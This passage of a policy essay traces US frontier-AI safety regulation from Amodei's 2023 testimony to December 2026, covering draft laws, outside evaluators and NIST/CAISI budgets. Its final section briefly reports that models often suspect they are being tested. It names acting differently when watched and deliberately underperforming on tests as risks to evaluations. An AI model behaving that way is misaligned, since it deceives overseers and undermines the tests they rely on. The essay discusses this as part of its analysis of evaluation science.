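Altman's warning applies more to tests at checkpoints during training than to tests before release. If every model waits three months before release, customers get each one three months late, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next because the company can train the successor in the meantime. Delays at checkpoints do add up, because they can stop the training itself. Even a single three-month wait could lose customers to the best Chinese open-weight models, which trail by only months. Altman's argument supports fast tests and care with checkpoints, but it doesn't justify selling an untested model that could help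 build a weapon.

### Amodei's explanation

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explained the years of asking only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless work and missed the main dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law later.

The essay's account is wrong about 2023, though it describes 2024 much better. In July 2023, Dario Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests and told the senators that "whatever we do, it has to happen fast", although he already knew that the science was immature.

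After July 2023, Anthropic began working under its own scaling policy. Amodei reported that with a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. That experience was a respectable reason for him to change his mind, but it counts against writing the tests into a statute, which he had never requested. He had told Blumenthal that the tests must be able to change, and Anthropic's June comment had warned policymakers against static standards. Congress could have required models by law to pass tests and let an agency set them.

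His 2023 list also held up better than the essay suggests. Hacking became urgent before biology did, but it was on the list. Testers using the list would have been measuring hacking ability for some time before Claude Mythos Preview, the model he cites as proof of the danger, appeared in 2026. However, the list omitted automated AI research, which Anthropic now ranks among the four main risks.

Elsewhere in the essay he gave a more convincing reason, that measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible". *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. But Anthropic had helped to soften one of the strictest bills, so it bears some responsibility for what was possible.

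### The return to binding tests

The essay returned to the aircraft comparison. Amodei now wanted rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, with compulsory outside testing for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but only because of these risks and with protection against political favouritism. Bias, copyright and misinformation were no longer on his list.

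Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the obligations would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 2023 figure, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. The revenue and spending thresholds address much of the objection about incumbents, because they exempt start-ups. They would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

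Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to bring in an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted safety reports and the most capable models, and would publish its own judgment. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random.

The framework is weaker than the essay's comparison with aircraft implies. A developer publishes test results when it releases a model and a risk report every six months, and the outside evaluator reviews the report. A new model never has to wait for an outsider's approval. If the agency finds a violation, it can seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and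 says lawmakers could start with something lighter. Under one option, the agency could act only if the developer or the evaluator found significant risk, or if the evaluation itself was defective. An aviation regulator with those powers would have to wait for the manufacturer or its inspector to report a fault. The framework is closer to the recall power that Blumenthal suggested and Amodei accepted than to the test Amodei had proposed.

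Anthropic's plan still goes further than OpenAI's, which was published eight days earlier and does not let the outside evaluator block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what OpenAI's plan needs does not yet exist, including definitions of the danger thresholds and institutions to do the assessing. Anthropic concedes much the same about its own plan.

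In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. His article is an opinion piece about a discussion draft, but if he is right, Anthropic was offering Congress less than its chief executive had asked for in June.

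### The law in December 2026

No American statute requires a frontier model to pass a safety test. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will cut the reporting time to 72 hours from 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, though auditors will not have the power to fail a model.

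Amodei welcomed a June 2026 federal executive order as an incremental step. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way that argues for compulsory vetting, describes the existing federal vetting as voluntary. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, and the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

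Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with requirements for independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It grew out of a June draft that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would have barred some state laws on model development for three years. Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines deployment as making a model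 available to a third party, which excludes a company's internal use, much as Amodei's 2023 proposal did.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to what Amodei requested in 2023, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the current "voluntary" vetting is not entirely voluntary. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties caused by their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if it passed early in 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028, two years after the end of the period Amodei had warned the Senate about.

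*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed another bill, which would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is rigorous. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the company asked Congress to leave state laws in place if the federal law falls short of that.

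Anthropic and OpenAI have let in some outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays. Anthropic had suggested placing auditors inside companies in its June 2023 comment, partly because outsiders then depended heavily on a company's own staff to get the most out of its models. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants to make independent monitors compulsory for every company. For now, each company chooses its evaluators and decides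 whether to release a model that those evaluators think is dangerous.

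## Public funding for the science of measuring AI

Amodei's third recommendation was that Congress fund research into a reliable way to tell dangerous models from safe ones, because access to a model does an evaluator little good without one. He told the senators that it is hard to discover everything a system might do wrong without first releasing it widely, and that wide release is what creates the risk.

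If a model gives dangerous instructions in one conversation out of a million, testers who hold 10,000 ordinary conversations with it have about a 1% chance of seeing this even once. After release, at ten million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times daily. Real testers have better odds because they look where they expect trouble, but they have to guess where that is.

This is why Amodei warned that a required test could become a rubber stamp, which every model passed without anyone learning whether the models were safe. But he was much too hopeful about what good measurement would achieve. "Once we measure that, I feel it's all going to work out well," he said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. Crash tests make cars safer because a manufacturer that does badly loses sales or can't sell the car at all, and measurement without such consequences changes much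 less.

### Why NIST and NAIRR

Amodei wanted NIST to oversee the work because measurement is its official job. It had also been involved in AI for decades. In the 1990s, researchers used its databases to build MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which teams compared their image-recognition programs. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) cites MNIST as an example of a shared test that helped a field advance.

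NIST has no power to punish companies. This makes them more willing to let it examine their products, but it would also make it harder for NIST to oversee compulsory tests. Amodei said that measurement and enforcement had to work together, but he did not specify who would do the enforcing.

His other choice was NAIRR, the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers public access to computing power and data. It was still a proposal in July 2023. In January, a federal task force had estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Amodei thought NAIRR could fund research on testing "in the public interest rather than tied to a corporation", and would let more people study the risks and work on countermeasures.

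NIST would run tests, and university researchers using NAIRR's computers would invent better ones and check the companies' claims. Those computers let researchers study open-weight models, but they can examine an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI only if the company agrees.

### The April 2023 memo

Anthropic had requested funding for the NIST half of this plan three months before the hearing. In *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), a memo aimed at the congressional subcommittees that set the agency's budget, it asked for $15 million more than NIST's AI programmes had received in 2023, and for 22 more posts, which would have roughly doubled the AI staff. NIST had already asked for $5 million of that increase and about 11 of the posts, so Anthropic's own addition was $10 million and 11 people.

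According to Anthropic's reading of budget documents, NIST's 2020 submission was the last to secure all the AI money and staff the agency wanted. It led to 12 new posts at the start of 2021, but staffing levelled off from 2022. NIST sought $25 million more for AI in 2021 but only $5 million more for 2024, although AI models had improved in that time. These figures are approximate because NIST combined AI with other programmes in some years.

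Under the proposal, NIST would catalogue the tests that companies and universities already used, check whether they were scientifically valid, and design new ones where existing tests fell short. It would also write standards for finding weaknesses in open-ended systems and for disclosing how complex systems work, and agree on international standards with allies.

The most ambitious item was a voluntary test facility for language models, modelled on NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. Developers submit their software to that programme, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. Customers can then compare products, which gives developers with poor scores a reason to improve their software and resubmit it. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of searches that failed to find a matching face in a large database fell from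 4% to 0.2%. In 2019, NIST also found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, a difference that a single average score would have hidden.

The tests were only part of the reason for the improvement, since a new generation of neural networks arrived in the same years. Face recognition is also easier to score than a chatbot, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, while experts can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon. Competition over scores also has both benefits and risks for chatbots. Every developer wants to advertise a low error rate, but a high score on a test of biological knowledge can be both a selling point and a sign of danger.

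In April, Anthropic described more money for NIST as a "shovel ready" idea that would complement other AI policies, and the test facility it had in mind was voluntary. By July, Amodei wanted compulsory tests with a pass mark. The two requests are compatible, because a test has to exist before a law can require it, and Anthropic had called measurement a prerequisite for regulation. But although companies can use bad results from a voluntary test to improve their products, requiring them to pass gives them a reason to train their models for the test.

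The $15 million increase that Anthropic requested equals a little over an hour of investment in start-ups, at the $10 billion a month Russell had cited. Even if his estimate was ten times too high, the increase would equal about 11 hours. Bengio wanted spending on safety to match spending on making AI more capable. By Russell's figure, that would have required about 8,000 times Anthropic's request each year.

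### What Congress paid for

The American fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The amounts below are for NIST or its AI testing unit.

| Fiscal year | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | NIST: $25 million more for AI | Less than that |
| 2024 | NIST: $5 million more for AI; Anthropic: $15 million more | Up to $10 million for the new AI Safety Institute; NIST's total fell by about a tenth |
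| 2025 | Biden administration: about $48 million more for AI, mainly for the institute | A full-year stopgap law, with $1.16 billion for NIST in total |
| 2026 | Trump administration: large cuts across the science agencies | Up to $55 million for AI at NIST, including up to $10 million for CAISI; NIST's total rose to $1.85 billion |
| 2027 | Trump administration: cuts to NIST; House bill: $20 million a year for CAISI | The bill passed its committee in June 2026 |

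In November 2023, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, housed within NIST. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. This was close to the government role Amodei had wanted, except that the companies took part voluntarily. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late October 2026, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

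The unit was renamed, but its budget was up to $10 million in both 2024 and 2026. Amodei's slower estimate of AI progress implies that the inputs to the leading models would have grown 32-fold over those two years.

Congress was more generous to NIST as a whole. Lawmakers largely rejected the science cuts proposed for 2026, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, by the engineering society ASME. ARI, an advocacy group that had lobbied for more NIST money, welcomed the increase to $1.85 billion, of which AI work could receive at most 3%. The White House then proposed cutting NIST again for 2027, in a budget that would increase spending on AI and quantum research, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026).

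In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved Jay Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032. An authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress must still provide the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill.

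NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024, with companies donating computing time and services alongside the federal agencies. The Biden administration asked for $30 million for its second year. At that rate, six years would cost $180 million, about 7% of the task force's estimate. Within days of Amodei's testimony, members of Congress had introduced a bill to make the programme permanent. Three years later, a new version passed the same House committee by 29 votes to 0. Obernolte argued, much as Amodei had, that advanced research might otherwise happen only in private at large companies.

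### How good the tests are now

Anthropic described weaknesses in existing tests in an October 2023 post, *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*. Its researchers had found that trivial changes to a popular multiple-choice test, such as labelling the answers (1) instead of (A), could change a model's accuracy by about five percentage points. On a test of social bias, some of its models scored zero, which indicates no bias. Anthropic was pleased with the result until it found that the models weren't answering the questions. It asked governments to fund research on tests that others could repeat, and had made a similar request in its June comment to the NTIA.

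Researchers have since learned to avoid many of these mistakes. The randomised trials of novices in biology, for example, were a great advance on Anthropic's 2023 study. The federal government has been slower. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Uplift was the most important thing to measure to assess Amodei's biological warning, and the draft appeared four months after the period he had warned about.

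NIST has also begun to build something like the test facility in Anthropic's memo. NIST (2026) published a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation on 24 July 2026, almost three years after the hearing. Developers may volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on hidden data so that nobody can train a model on the answers. Each developer learns how its model compares with competing systems, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will grow in four phases, and the first accepts only a few outside models. NIST announced that the first three tasks concern image analysis, whereas Amodei wanted testers to examine national-security dangers first.

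CAISI's partnership with the data company Scale AI is closer to what Amodei recommended. In October it produced DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risk from AI models with chemistry knowledge (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the models have become harder to test. METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR chose tasks with answers it could check, but much real research has no such answers. Longer tasks also make human comparisons more expensive. Timing three people on each of 100 27-hour tasks takes 8,100 hours, or $810,000 at $100 an hour. If the trend continues for a year, tasks at the limit will be ten times as long and the same comparison will cost about $8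 million, most of CAISI's annual budget.

Money can't so easily solve the other difficulty, that models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such an evaluation checks how a model behaves, for instance whether it sabotages work or escapes its restrictions. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. This is less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model that solves a hard chemistry problem has shown that it can, whatever it suspects, though one that fails might be holding back.

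In 2023, Amodei worried that some bad behaviour would be too rare for testers to find. Testers now also face bad behaviour that disappears when they look for it. Their tools are much better than they were in 2023, but I don't think the science is mature enough to support a simple pass mark for behaviour.

### Whether more money would help

Outside testers face some obstacles besides funding. They need access to unreleased models, which companies grant on their own terms. Testers also need specialists whom the companies want to hire, but ordinary federal pay scales stop a little below $200,000 a year. Obernolte's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could employ. He proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too.

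But a larger budget would ease several of these problems. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing or outside experts. Anthropic's 2023 request worked out at about $680,000 per new post, so the company evidently meant the money to cover more than salaries. The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and has published much of the recent public evidence on dangerous capabilities. This doesn't prove that its larger budget was the reason, but it makes the American budget look hard to defend.

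CAISI's worst problems in 2026 were in how it was run. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a director who was hired and fired within days in April and a replacement who resigned after a few months. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hoped this would bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics feared that politics would bias its findings.

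The White House has also disclosed little about its own testing plans. On 3 August it announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). There are good reasons to keep test questions about weapons secret, but they don't apply to every measure and result. NIST's face-recognition tests influenced developers because anyone could read the scores.
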